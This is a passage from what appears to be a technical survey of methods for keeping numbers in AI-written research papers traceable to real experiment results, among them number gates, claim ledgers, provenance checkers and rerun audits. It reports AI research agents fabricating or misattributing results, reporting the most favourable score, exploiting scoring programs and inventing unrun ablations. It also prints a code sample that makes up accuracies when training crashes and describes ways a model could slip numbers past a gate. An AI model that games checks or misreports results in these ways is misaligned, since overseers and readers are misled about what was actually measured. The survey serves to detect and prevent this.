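Suppose that at the ablation's table cell, the model gives 90% probability to tokens containing digits, 6% to the start of a macro, 3% to the word "not" and 1% to everything else. Forbidding digits changes these probabilities to 0%, 60%, 30% and 10%.

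A simple ban on digits would break a LaTeX paper, which needs them in equations, column widths and citation keys such as `smith2024`. It is also easy to get around, since the model can write "eighty-two percent". A more workable design makes the model write each paragraph as a list of text segments and references:

```
[{"text": "The new method reached a mean accuracy of "},
 {"ref": "new_method.test_accuracy.mean"},
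 {"text": ", against "},
 {"ref": "baseline.test_accuracy.mean"},
 {"text": " for the baseline."}]
```

The software does not allow digits in text segments or references to entries missing from the registry. The model therefore cannot use an undefined name, but it can still pick the wrong entry. Equations and other material that needs digits can go in separate files.

Developers who run an open-weight model themselves control its token probabilities, so they can block digits directly. With a commercial model, they may only be able to specify an output format. That can limit the references to a closed list, but it may not keep digits out of the text. Restricted decoding is also awkward for coding agents like the one in Jr. AI Scientist, because the same model writes code and commands that need digits. In those cases, scanning the saved file is more practical.

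Nobody seems to have published a test of a digit ban in an AI scientist system. The closest method in Fan and colleagues' comparison is an output schema that let the model choose the numbers. The schema lowered the flag score from 0.55 to 0.35 on the brain reports and from 0.27 to 0.25 on the trial reports.

### Fixed sentence forms

Even a model that can't type a digit still chooses which results to mention and what to say about them. Fan and colleagues remove most of this choice with a method they call claim-locked reporting:

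1. A program turns the statistical results into a ledger of claims. Each claim has its numbers, their source, a direction such as "increased", and a limit on how strongly the text may state it.
2. Another program checks every claim against a fixed list of statistical risks.
3. If a claim carries a risk, a third program lowers its permitted strength or removes the claim. It can never raise the strength.
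4. Code prints the numbers, tables and directions from the ledger.
5. The language model writes short connecting paragraphs under the remaining restrictions.

In the obesity study, 10,041 brain connections differed between the two groups. After adjustment for body mass index, which had been used to define the groups, only 8 differed. The ledger puts both counts in one claim and forbids phrases such as "independent obesity effect". A model that only had to choose a correct number could have reported the 10,041 alone.

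The most useful comparison is with a "hybrid template", in which the model chooses the values and code prints them in fixed text, much as with macros. The table shows the flag scores for five of the methods and the results of a manual check of whether trial reports stated the direction of the effect correctly.

| Method | Flag score, brain reports | Flag score, trial reports | Trial reports with the direction reversed |
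|---|---|---|---|
| Free writing | 0.55 | 0.27 | 14 of 117 |
| Instruction only | 0.55 | 0.25 | 10 of 112 |
| Check and rewrite | 0.90 | 0.24 | 11 of 109 |
| Hybrid template | 0.00 | 0.11 | 17 of 119 |
| Claim-locked | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0 of 116 |

The hybrid template had no flagged numbers in the brain reports, but it reversed the direction of the effect in more trial reports than any other method. Code that prints the right value doesn't stop the model from writing "increased" instead of "decreased". Claim-locked reports never reversed the direction, largely by design, since the ledger fixes it before the model writes. The totals leave out reports without a clear direction.

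Most flags in the claim-locked trial reports were false alarms, so their flag score of 0.23 is less bad than it looks. Fan and colleagues sorted the flagged numbers into parsing errors, harmless details and fabricated results. They found no fabricated results in the claim-locked reports, compared with about 2.5% for the hybrid template and 5.9% for free writing. Their own team did the manual checks.

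Fixed forms are less flexible because someone must define the possible claims and risks for each field. The trial test also left out results with no significant difference, which are common in ablation studies and would need a neutral form. But claim-locking was faster with DeepSeek as the writer, taking a median of 77 seconds per brain report, compared with 112 for free writing and 295 for checking and rewriting.

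*A Scientific Claim Stability Framework for Evaluating MRI Morphometry Pipelines* (2026) generates whole claims about brain measurements from templates. When the evidence falls below a preset threshold, the system uses a "weak-support" template that presents the claim as exploratory. It also rejects or flags text with unfilled placeholders, invalid values or banned wording.

For the invented study, the rules could be as follows:

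| What the registry contains | Sentence form |
|---|---|
| A difference and a significance test that meets the preset threshold | "The new method outperforms the baseline by …" |
| A difference but no test | "The new method's mean was … higher. The study did not test this difference for significance." |
| Fewer completed than planned seeds | Add "over … of … planned seeds" |
| No result for the ablation | "The study did not run the ablation." |

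The study as it stands gets the second form with the third added. If the crashed run later succeeds with 0.790, the code replaces "higher" with "lower", which avoids the "gain of -0.2 percentage points" that simple macros produced. A system could use these forms for the main comparisons in the abstract and results section, and macros with a gate everywhere else.

### Years, settings and other exceptions

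A gate that blocks every typed number makes a normal paper impossible to write, while one with loose exceptions gives the model a way around it. These rules cover the common cases:

| Case | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Year | "introduced in 2017" | Allow only in a citation or a date macro |
| Name with digits | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Allow exact names from a list |
| Table or figure number | "Table 2" | Let LaTeX number it |
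| Setting | A learning rate of 0.001 | Insert it from the configuration saved with the run |
| Result from a cited paper | "The original paper reports 0.835" | Insert it from a literature record, with the citation in the same sentence |
| Number word | "twice", "three of five" | Let code choose the word from registry values |
| Comparison without digits | "clearly outperforms" | Require a reference to a comparison entry |

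Exempting every whole number from 1900 to 2099 as a year would also exempt a count of 2,000 test images. The model rarely needs to type a year, because most citation styles that show one print it automatically.

Settings should come from the record of the run, because the plan and the code's defaults may differ from what ran. They also need a table separate from the results. Otherwise the gate could accept a training setting as a measured result, as in the agent paper that reported 0.1000 from a configuration file.

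When a system quotes a result from another paper, its record of that result should hold the value, the metric, the dataset, the citation and the exact passage. XCIENTIST, the system in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, keeps a verbatim quotation with much of the evidence it extracts from papers. A program can check that the quotation contains the number and that the paper contains the quotation. It can't easily check whether the paper's experiments and the system's own used comparable conditions, so a results table should clearly mark quoted values and keep them separate from the results of the system's own runs.

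*Number words.* The scan should include spelled-out numbers and words such as "half", "double", "both", "all" and "none". "One" is often a pronoun, so the gate might check it only before a noun such as "seed" or "dataset". Code can allow "twice" when the ratio is between 1.95 and 2.05, and it can build "three of five" from two stored counts. In the invented study, the gate blocks "over three seeds" because the registry records only two completed runs.

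*Comparisons without digits.* One of the free-writing reports in Fan and colleagues' test quoted a trial's values correctly but reversed the direction of the effect. It still scored a perfect 1.00 on FActScore, an automatic measure of factual support, and a gate that checks only digits would also have passed it.

The writing model can mark such a claim in the source, for example as `\claim{new_vs_baseline}{outperforms}`. A program then checks the direction against the registry and allows "significantly" only if a test result supports it. "Clearly" has no agreed statistical meaning, so the simplest rule is to ban it. To find claims that the model didn't mark, the gate can search for words such as "better", "improves" and "comparable". A fixed list will still miss phrases like "leaves the baseline far behind". A language model could also search for these, as long as it only flags sentences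 and doesn't approve them.

The list of exceptions should be in a file that the writing model can't edit. Otherwise, the model could get any number past the gate by labeling it as a setting.

### AutoResearchClaw's gate

AutoResearchClaw has a working gate that compares values, and its first check stops the system from drafting a paper if the experiments produced no usable metric. In a study with different amounts of human guidance, 13 of 70 runs ended without a valid paper, 11 of them at this check. The causes included missing software, datasets that wouldn't load and experiments too large for the time available. Liu and colleagues defend the block as a safety check, but they suggest that a future version could write a draft that states what went wrong.

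After the model has written the paper, a program extracts every numerical claim again and compares it with the registry entries for the same condition. If a number in the abstract, experiments or results has no match, the system rejects the whole document. In other sections, the program replaces the unmatched number with a visible placeholder.

This division makes sense because an unmatched number in related work may be a legitimate quotation, while one in the results section is much more likely to be an error. But discussions and conclusions often repeat the main findings, and the system merely replaces a wrong number there with a placeholder. Abstracts and experiment sections also normally contain years and settings, and Liu and colleagues list no exceptions for these, so anyone who builds a similar gate will need to add them.

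Matching by condition catches a baseline value in a sentence about the new method. It may miss swapped values in a sentence that names both conditions, such as "The new method reached 0.812, against 0.820 for the baseline", because each value belongs to one of the conditions named. To catch the swap, the gate must link each value to its own condition, which is easy in a table with labelled rows but harder in prose.

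Placeholders can also conflict with other instructions. The AI Scientist v2, for example, tells its writing model to fill every placeholder. The model might then replace the gate's placeholder with another invented number in the next revision. The prompt should say that only a registry reference or a rewritten sentence can replace the gate's placeholder.

If the system returns a rejected draft to the model, the error message shouldn't list acceptable values, or the model may pick whichever one passes. Limiting retries also helps, because each new number the model types could match an acceptable value by accident.

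### What happened without the gate

Liu and colleagues' test of the system without verification gives some idea of the gate's effect. For each of the ten topics, they kept the highest-scoring of three papers and counted a score of at least 5 out of 10 as acceptance.

| | With verification | Without verification |
|---|---|---|
| Topics with a finished paper | 10 | 10 |
| Accepted papers | 3 | 5 |
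| Accepted papers with values found in no record | 0 | 3 |
| Mean quality score | 5.62 | 5.48 |

If only papers without unrecorded values count, the full system did better, with three accepted papers against two.

The sample is too small to show that removing the gate raises acceptance. If the ten papers in each group were independent and the gate made no difference, the group without it would still lead by at least two acceptances about a third of the time. The evidence that the gate reduces fabrication is stronger but still uncertain. At least three papers written without verification contained unrecorded values and none written with it did, a difference that would occur by chance about one time in ten.

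Liu and colleagues also did the audit themselves, and they describe no blinding. They looked for values missing from the records, which is nearly the same test the gate applies. A clean result for the full system therefore confirms that the gate blocked such values, but it doesn't show that the papers were free of misattributed values.

They describe the scores without verification as inflated, since a reviewer may be more likely to accept a paper if invented numbers make it look complete. More papers were accepted without verification, which fits this explanation, but the mean score fell slightly. Jr. AI Scientist gives more direct evidence, because its review scores rose when the writing model added ablations that had never been run.

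Choosing the best of several drafts makes this problem worse. Suppose 30% of drafts contain a fabricated value, and these always score higher than drafts without one. If the system keeps the best of three, the chance that it keeps a draft with a fabricated value is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The gate should therefore remove drafts with unmatched numbers before the reviewer scores them.

### Checks during revision

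Any later edit can add numbers the model typed itself to a clean first draft. AutoResearchClaw runs its gate after review and revision, which protects the final paper. But a single check at the end can't show which revision pass introduced an error, and Jr. AI Scientist makes twelve of them. The scan takes almost no time, so a system can run it after every edit and return to the last accepted draft if the edit fails the scan.

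The system can also compare the registry references before and after each pass. A style edit shouldn't change them. A pass that shortens the paper may remove some, but it could delete "over two of three planned seeds" and leave the mean, which would make the result look more complete than it is. The gate wouldn't catch this because the remaining numbers are correct, so the registry should list which references must appear together.

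The system should sort review comments before they reach the writing model. The model can handle requests for clearer wording. Requests for another statistic should go to the program that computes registry entries, and requests for a new experiment should go back to the experiment stage. If no time or money is left, the paper can list the missing experiment as a limitation.

AutoResearchClaw's test of human guidance shows why late text edits can't replace this step. The system produced valid papers on 8 of 10 topics when it received scripted expert advice only before the experiments, and on 6 when it received the same kind of advice only afterward. The late advice raised the average score of the valid papers from 4.28 to 5.08, but it couldn't supply missing results.

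### A ledger for changed results

To find outdated sentences, the system needs a record of which results each sentence depends on. *AutoResearch* (Kumar, Lagun and colleagues, 2026) describes a ledger that links each claim to the evidence that supports it and the sentences that express it. If a claim loses evidence it needs, the ledger marks the claim as "stale" and its sentences as "blocked". The system can't export the paper until each blocked sentence has valid support again or is removed.

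The ledger can record that a claim needs several pieces of evidence at once. A claim c counts as live if

(there is a set S in 𝒮(c) whose members are all live) and (every member of R(c) and D(c) is live).

Here 𝒮(c) contains the sets of evidence that would each be enough to support the claim c. R(c) contains evidence the claim always needs, and D(c) contains other dependencies, such as the code version.

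In the invented study, "The new method scores higher than the baseline" depends on both means, a1 and a3, so its only support set is {a1, a3}. If someone repeats a baseline run and replaces a1, the claim becomes stale. The new baseline mean isn't linked to the claim automatically, so a person or program must link it, which is a natural point to check whether the sentence is still true. If the ledger had stored a1 and a3 as two independent supports, the claim would not have become stale, because a3 had not changed.

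Kumar and colleagues tested the ledger on 815 changes to synthetic records. It found every claim that had lost its support, while a version with only independent links found 20.5% of them. They treat this as a check of the software, not a measure of real performance, because the program that generated the records also supplied the correct links.

The test with faulty links is more informative for a real system. When 5% of the links were missing, 17.2% of invalid sentences escaped the block, and when 10% were missing, 24.2% did. The rate rises this quickly because a claim may need several links, and losing one can leave it unprotected. Adding 10% superfluous links at random also let 23.4% of invalid sentences escape, because a false link can look like alternative support.

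They also replayed 13 real changes from nine scientific software projects, including scikit-learn. In all 13 cases the ledger flagged the outdated statement and cleared it after the new evidence was in place. But the developers had written the links, and a fixed program stood in for the research agent. A study with real agents is planned but hasn't been run, so nobody knows how many links a writing model would miss. Since macros already link each printed number to its source, missing links are most likely to affect sentences without numbers.

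### A write, audit and repair loop

XCIENTIST checks its reports in a loop. After the model writes the text, an auditor compares function names, settings and file paths with the project, and checks claims against results and cited papers. It scores the report out of 100, giving faithfulness to the source material the most weight, and lists problems by priority. The writing model must confirm each problem in the source code before fixing it. The loop ends when the score exceeds 90 or after three rounds.

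A total score is a poor way to block individual numbers. A report with one fabricated result could still score above 90 if everything else is good, and a report that never reaches 90 leaves the loop after the third round anyway. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* acknowledges that the score doesn't guarantee every claim is correct.

The available test results cover the whole system. An audit across three research tasks checked whether experiments supported the claims in each system's records. It counted a claim as a problem if the evidence contradicted it or the records didn't contain enough information to decide.

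| System | Claims checked | Contradicted | Not verifiable | Share with a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 137 | 1 | 7 | 6% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 59 | 4 | 11 | 25% |
| EvoScientist | 56 | 0 | 18 | 32% |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 56 | 2 | 23 | 45% |

XCIENTIST did best overall, mainly because its records let the auditor verify more claims. Confirmed contradictions were rare in every system, and EvoScientist had none. The effect of XCIENTIST's repair loop is unknown, because the system also keeps detailed experiment records and has separate programs that check each stage, and no test ran it without the loop.

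A number gate would be easy to add to such a loop as a separate condition. The audit score could guide improvements to the explanation and structure, but a single unmatched number would keep the report in the loop, regardless of its score or the number of rounds completed.

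## Tracing each reported number to the run that produced it

A number gate works only inside the system that writes the paper. An auditor who receives a finished paper has to establish each printed value's *provenance*, the recorded path from the value back to the run, file and code that produced it. This requires the study's files as well as the PDF.

If the system used programmatic insertion, much of the path from each number to its run already exists. For each macro, the auditor opens the registry entry, recomputes the value from the raw result files listed there, and checks that the condition, metric and statistic fit the sentence. A macro whose value an agent typed by hand has no entry, so the auditor has to trace it like any other typed number. Finding a typed number's value somewhere in the result files is very weak evidence that it came from the right run.

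### Why a match proves so little

A misattributed number nearly always passes the search, because the value really is in the files. An invented number often passes too, by chance. Suppose the files hold N independent values, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the paper reports a wrong value with d decimals. Each stored value rounds to the reported one with probability 10^−d, so the probability that at least one of them does is

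1 − (1 − 10^−d)^N.

| Stored values searched | 2 decimals | 3 decimals | 4 decimals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% | 2% |
| 2,000 | over 99.9% | 86% | 18% |

A wrong accuracy reported to three decimals has an 86% chance of matching at least one of 2,000 stored values. If the auditor searches only the ten entries for the right condition, the chance falls to about 1%. AutoResearchClaw's gate reduces false matches in this way when it compares a number only with entries for that number's condition.

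Real results cluster, however. If ten accuracies for one condition all lie between 0.81 and 0.83, they can take only about 20 values at three decimals. A wrong number from the same range then matches one of them with probability 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The auditor should therefore also match the metric and the statistic, which usually leaves a single entry.

A plain search works just as poorly in practice. It found a match for 208 of the 211 results from *Into the Unknown* papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled by hand, including 50 of the 53 unsupported ones. That is 94% of the unsupported results, in line with the 87–95% acceptance rate mentioned earlier.

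### A checker that compares labels as well as values

Their alternative is a program that also compares the words around a reported number with the labels around a stored one. It uses no language model, so the same paper and files always produce the same verdicts. It works in six steps:

1. **Collect the reported numbers.** The program reads the LaTeX source, replaces numeric macros with their values and extracts every number with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent. It skips whole numbers, most of which are counts or years, and numbers with only one significant digit. Each remaining number keeps its context, which is the surrounding 160 characters in running text, or the row label, column header and caption in a table.
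2. **Index the evidence.** Every number in a machine-written result file becomes an entry with its own context, such as the path of JSON keys, the CSV column header or the full log line. The program sets aside bulk data, for example CSV files with more than 200 rows, because a paper rarely reports a single value from such a file.
3. **Match the value.** A stored value u matches a reported value v with d decimals if |u − v| ≤ ½ × 10^−d. For percentages, the program also tries 100u, so that 8.04% matches 0.0804.
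4. **Score the context.** If C is the set of words around the reported number and E the set of words around the entry, the score is |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|). It rises with the number of shared words and falls when either context contains many others. The program keeps the highest score among the matching entries.
5. **Compare with nearby false values.** The program repeats the search with up to ten altered values, called decoys, in the same sentence or cell. They differ from the reported number by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units in its last decimal place, in both directions. For 0.4583, they run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.
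6. **Give a verdict.** The number is *certified* if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than that of all ten decoys. It is *untraced* if no entry outside the bulk data matches its value. Otherwise it is *unattributed*, which means that the value exists but the program could not tie it to the right result.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues work through two examples. In the first, a paper reports that the half-chain entropy rises to 0.8749 bits. Two entries match, and the better one is 0.87487 under the key `half_chain_entropy_bits`. It scores 0.38, no decoy scores as high, and the checker certifies the number. The second is the encoder result of 0.1000 that turned out to be a training setting. The value matches 24 entries, so a plain search would accept it. But the best match, the setting itself, scores only 0.11, and the checker leaves the number unattributed. The human labels agree with both verdicts,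 although 0.11 is very close to the threshold.

The invented study shows why the checker needs the decoys. Suppose the paper gives the baseline's 0.812 as the new method's mean. The words around the number are "new", "method", "test", "accuracy" and "mean", and those around the baseline's entry are "baseline", "test", "accuracy" and "mean". They share three of six words, so the score is 3 / (√6 × √5), or 0.55, far above the threshold. But the checker does not certify 0.812, because one of the decoys, 0.820, matches the new method's mean with a perfect score of 1. If all the new method's scores had been around 0.84, no decoy would have matched them and the checker would have certified the wrong number.

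The checker would not apply this test to the study's original error, the misplaced "± 0.006", because that number has only one significant digit. It would also miss the false "over three seeds", since it doesn't extract counts.

### How far a certificate can be trusted

Alfaqeeh and colleagues fixed both thresholds before they labelled any numbers. The checker certified 85 of the 211 results, and 78 of these were traceable (92%, with a 95% confidence interval of 84–97%). In papers set aside for a final test, 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable. But the checker has low recall. It certifies only about a third of traceable numbers, and it settles about 23% of all reported results.

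The table shows what each part of the checker contributes. The last column gives the share of deliberately altered values that each rule would accept.

| Rule | Numbers accepted | Of these, traceable | Altered values accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value anywhere in the files | 208 | 158 | 87% |
| Context score only | 103 | 95 | 19% |
| Decoys only | 120 | 104 | 4% |
| Context score and decoys | 85 | 78 | 1% |

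Most of the protection against misattribution comes from the context score. Adding the decoys removed only one of the eight unsupported numbers that still passed, and it also removed 17 correct ones. The decoys mainly prevent chance matches, which were rare in this sample but would matter more for an agent that invents numbers freely. An auditor who worries only about misplaced values could leave out the decoys and certify more numbers.

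Counting shared words worked better than measuring similarity in meaning. Alfaqeeh and colleagues replaced the word count with sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text means. On 129 results not used for tuning, the embedding version certified 21 numbers, compared with 57 for the original. Labels such as `rel_l2_std` probably explain the difference, because only the last three letters distinguish a standard deviation from a mean.

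The checker therefore works best when the files have descriptive labels. A registry entry called `new_method.test_accuracy.mean` shares most of its words with the sentence that reports it. An entry labeled only with a random code would share none, so a registry that uses such codes also needs readable fields for the condition and metric.

### An uncertified number may still be correct

Uncertified numbers are usually not false. In the final test, 19 of the 31 uncertified numbers were traceable, as were 61 of 95 in the earlier sample. Weighted to represent all the numbers in the papers, these shares are 57% for the final test and 72% for the earlier sample.

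Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker had missed. For 13, the checker found the right entry, but its score fell just below the threshold, typically because the sentence reported several numbers. For another 6, the decoys matched equally well, as happens in a large grid of similar results. For the other 18, the wrong entry scored highest, most often a log line or an entry with a vague label. These problems are all in the writing or the record-keeping, and none makes the number wrong.

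They also gave a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, the human annotators' instructions, each number's context and the three best-matching entries. It recognized 95% of the traceable numbers but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7. All 19 were misattributed, so the model was weakest on what seems to be the most common error in these papers.

The two methods make different mistakes, so their disagreements are informative. The following counts come from the 129 results not used for tuning:

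| Checker | Language model | Numbers | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | Traceable | 52 | 1 |
| Certified | Not traceable | 5 | 5 |
| Not certified | Traceable | 50 | 10 |
| Not certified | Not traceable | 22 | 19 |

Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest letting the checker certify what it can and using the language model to sort the rest for human review. The table suggests that a person should also review certified numbers that the model rejects, since all five of these were unsupported. A reviewer who read all 27 numbers that the model rejected would find 24 of the 35 unsupported ones. Reading the 50 that only the model accepted would turn up another 10. Five cases are too few for a firm rule, and the sample contains more certified numbers than a typical paper would.

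### Differences between agents

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran the checker on the benchmark's other papers. It finished on 99 papers that contained suitable numbers, with 14,577 such numbers in total. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's. The average for each of the other seven agents was between 8% and 17%.

The checker fails to certify most correct numbers, so these shares don't mean that the other agents got more than 80% of their numbers wrong. Alfaqeeh and colleagues argue that the gap between agents still reflects how traceable their numbers are. In the labelled sample, the checker certified 50% of Sol's traceable numbers and 49% of everyone else's, so it seems about equally likely to certify a traceable number whichever agent wrote it. However, the researchers deliberately drew about 40% of that sample from certified numbers,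 which pushes the two rates closer together.

The certified shares suggest that the checker works better on some agents' papers than on others. If 92% of certified numbers are correct for every agent, a certified share of 63% means that the checker confirmed at least 58% of Sol's correct numbers. For Astra, the minimum is about 70%. Both are far above the average recall of about a third, so these two agents' correct numbers must be easier to confirm. Clearer labels could explain this, and so could shorter lists of results, since Astra's papers contained about 28 suitable numbers each and the average paper about 147. Better reporting probably accounts for part of the gap, but the data don't show how much.

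Coverage is also limited, because the 99 papers include only four of Astra's 15 and seven of Sol's. The checker ran out of time on 15 papers with very large result files, and another 16 had folders too big for the available storage.

Claude Opus 5.5 is the hardest case to interpret. The benchmark's judge rated its integrity highly, and 99% of its reported values occur somewhere in its files, yet the checker certified only 14% of them. The judge looked mainly at headline values, so the other numbers may be much less reliable, or they may just appear in crowded sentences. Only hand-labelling more of this agent's numbers could show which explanation is right.

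### Google's Chain-of-Evidence standard

A system can record which result each sentence describes as it writes, so that the checker doesn't have to infer it. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra et al., 2026) proposes a standard called Chain-of-Evidence, under which every claim in a paper must be traceable through recorded steps to its source. The paper also presents a system, ScientistOne, built to meet this standard.

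| Claim | What it must lead to | How ScientistOne checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | A real publication that fits the paper's description of it | A language model compares the claim with the abstract |
| Number | A recorded output, such as a log line | A program compares the two values |
| Method | The code that implements it | A program compares the wording with the experiment log |
| Conclusion | The numbers and methods it follows from | A language model looks for exaggeration and contradictions |

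*Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), written later by two of the team, uses a new name for the system and divides the requirement into completeness, meaning that every claim has a chain, and correctness, meaning that the chain supports the claim. In the invented study, the ablation's 0.811 would fail on completeness. The "± 0.006" would be complete but not correct if it were linked to the baseline's standard deviation.

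ScientistOne first writes an outline in which every factual claim has a tag naming its evidence, such as a line in the experiment log. A program checks that the evidence exists and that the main score equals the best run's score. A language model then criticizes the outline, and another call revises it. After at most two rounds, the system either writes the paper section by section or, if too few claims have support, abandons it. A claim verifier checks the finished draft again, because rewording can introduce new errors. Finally, the system removes the tags from the LaTeX, so a reader with only the PDF can't use them to find the evidence.

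Across 15 papers, the verifier matched 627 of 639 numbers (98%) to the log line that the writing model had named. Most of the 12 unmatched numbers were not results, such as the "80" in "80GB GPU". But the verifier accepts a difference of up to 5% and also checks the three log lines before and after the named one. In the invented study, the baseline's 0.812 and the new method's 0.820 differ by only 1%, so the verifier could accept either in place of the other. The 98% match rate therefore means that nearly every number had a similar value near the line the model named, which is weaker evidence than a match to the run that produced it.

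### Auditing five systems by rerunning their code

Meng and colleagues also designed an audit that needs no tags and works on any system's papers. It has four checks:

- **Score:** a language model extracts the paper's main result, and a program reruns the submitted code and compares the two. The allowed difference is 1%, or three standard deviations of the repeated runs if that is more.
- **Task rules:** language models vote on whether the code exploits the scoring program instead of solving the task.
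- **References:** a program looks up every bibliography entry in several databases.
- **Method:** language models vote on whether the paper describes the algorithm in the code.

Five systems each wrote 15 papers on five problems from computer systems research, such as finding the cheapest way to copy data between cloud providers. All used the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The score check leaves out one problem whose score depends on the hardware.

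| System | Main score reproduced | Broke task rules | References that don't exist | Method matches code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

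Four of the seven score failures by The AI Scientist v2 are misattributed numbers, where the writing model reported a score from a different stage of the experiments than the submitted code. In one case, the chosen code scored 22.79 but the paper gives 25.39, which belongs to an ablation. Searching the files for 25.39 would not have caught the error, because the number does appear there. Meng and colleagues say that the model picks the most favourable score, but one of the four papers reports a result that is too low, so confusion between similar values may explain some of the errors.

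AutoResearchClaw's papers contain a different kind of misattribution. One paper reports a score of 1,538,006.69 on a benchmark that runs from 0 to 1, because the system presented an internal measure as the benchmark score. A number gate would accept such a value unless it also checked the metric. A DeepScientist paper treats higher values of a cost as better, an error that recording the metric's direction would expose.

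Other failures are weaker evidence about the writing stage. Five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 programs crashed in the rerun because helper files were missing. Across all problems, including the one with hardware-dependent scores, the audit found 13 papers that gave the right metric with a wrong value. In nine of these, the difference was under 5%, which variation between runs could explain. But the paper's value was always the better one, so the systems may have been reporting their best run.

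The comparison favours ScientistOne, though less strongly than the table suggests. Its developers ran the test and adapted the other systems to these problems. For The AI Scientist v2, they changed how the system selects its final code but didn't regenerate the papers, so in all 15 runs the paper described a different algorithm from the one in the code. They exclude this system from comparisons on task rules and methods but keep its score results, some of which this change may also have affected.

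The score check also provides little evidence that tags prevent wrong numbers. DeepScientist reproduced 11 of 12 scores without tags, while ScientistOne reproduced all 12. Even a system that fails 20% of checks would have about a 7% chance of passing all 12. The check also covers only one number per paper. ScientistOne's advantage is much clearer for references and methods, although one of its papers described an "LLM-guided evolutionary search" when the code was a fixed procedure that never called a language model. Meng and colleagues didn't measure how many errors the audit misses.

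Checking claims didn't hurt the papers' reception, at least with an automated reviewer, which accepted 6 of ScientistOne's 15 papers and no more than 2 from any other system.

### Audit trails for individual claims

Auditors often can't decide whether a claim is true because the system didn't keep the records they need, as with the unverifiable claims in the *FABSCORE* and XCIENTIST audits. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, auditors also checked whether each system had run the design that its paper described. For InternAgent-1.5, they could not tell in 33 of 38 cases and confirmed no mismatches. For XCIENTIST, they could not tell in 7 of 122 cases.

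*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes a log format that would preserve this information. The format gives every draft, result file, code version and claim its own identifier and records how each was derived from others, whereas most agent logs list calls to models and tools in order.

In their example, a draft claims an accuracy gain of 4.2 percentage points, which is more than the recorded results support. The trail then contains six records:

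1. the experiment log, with a hash
2. the draft
3. the step that extracted the claim from the draft
4. the claim, with a link to one value in the results table
5. the check of the claim against that value
6. the verdict "unsupported", with both numbers

An auditor can request all unsupported claims at once instead of reading thousands of model calls. As in Wong's ledger, old records stay unchanged, so a corrected claim doesn't hide the original.

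The proposal includes a minimum version for systems that can't adopt the full format. One of its rules ties each score to a particular piece of code, not to the run as a whole. If the writing model of The AI Scientist v2 had received scores in this form, it could have seen that 25.39 came from an ablation. Yin and colleagues present only a design and have not tested whether such a log reduces errors. *Paper Pilot* similarly proposes linking every reported number to a code version, data hash, seed and log, but does not implement this.

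Systems that keep such trails still need a way to compare them. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, suggest four measures, mainly for agents that write reports from published literature:

- **Coverage:** the share of claims with a complete path to a source.
- **Soundness:** the share of links in which the source really supports the claim.
- **Openness about conflicts:** the share of contradictions between sources that the report mentions.
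- **Audit effort:** the average time an expert needs to check a claim.

If the faulty table in the invented study linked 0.820 and 0.006 to registry entries but left 0.811 without a link, coverage would be two out of three. Soundness would be one out of two, because the link for 0.006 points to the baseline. A system that reported only coverage could therefore look good even if its links led to the wrong results. Rasheed and colleagues also argue that automated research saves work only if checking a claim takes far less effort than producing it.

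### Publishing the record with the paper

None of these checks help readers who receive only a PDF. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing a structured research package, with the paper as one readable summary of it. The package has separate folders for the claims and reasoning, the code, the history of what the researchers tried, and the raw results. Each claim points to the experiments that support it. Failed attempts stay in the history, so readers could find an ablation that crashed or that the researchers abandoned.

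Language-model agents that used such packages answered 93.7% of questions about published studies correctly, compared with 72.4% for agents that had the PDF and the code repository. The success rate for reproducing results rose less, from 57.4% to 64.4%. These tests measured how useful the packages are to later researchers, not whether the format makes reported numbers more accurate.

Separate folders also allow a stricter rerun. An auditor can give an agent the code and the experimental plan but withhold the results folder, so the agent can't copy the expected value and claim to have reproduced it. The files must stay small enough to check, though. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had the complete folders of all 135 papers, but many were too large for their checker to finish.

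## Logged numbers that still mislead

An audit trail traces a number back only as far as the result file and the code that wrote it. The registry, the number gate and the provenance checker don't test whether the value in that file is a sound measurement. Alfaqeeh and colleagues point out that even a number their checker certifies can come from an unsound experiment. The code may have written an invented value or measured something that can't support the paper's conclusion.

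### Code that makes up its results

Suppose that training keeps crashing in the invented study, and the coding model "repairs" the script like this:

```
try:
    accuracy = train_and_test(condition, seed)
except Exception:
    accuracy = 0.81 + random.gauss(0, 0.006)
report_metric(condition, seed, accuracy)
```

The script now finishes every time. Each seed gets a slightly different accuracy, recorded at full precision, and the standard deviation looks normal. The registry stores these values, code inserts them into the paper, and the number gate accepts them. A read-only measuring module like AutoResearchClaw's doesn't help, because it records whatever the script outputs.

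*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) documented this behaviour in a benchmark of open-ended machine learning research. Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carried out the experiments for ten tasks, and in eight of them the reported results came from synthesized or placeholder data. In the logs, this often began with a runtime error or a missing software package. The agent then generated simulated results instead of stopping or reporting the failure, even when it had been instructed not to fabricate any.

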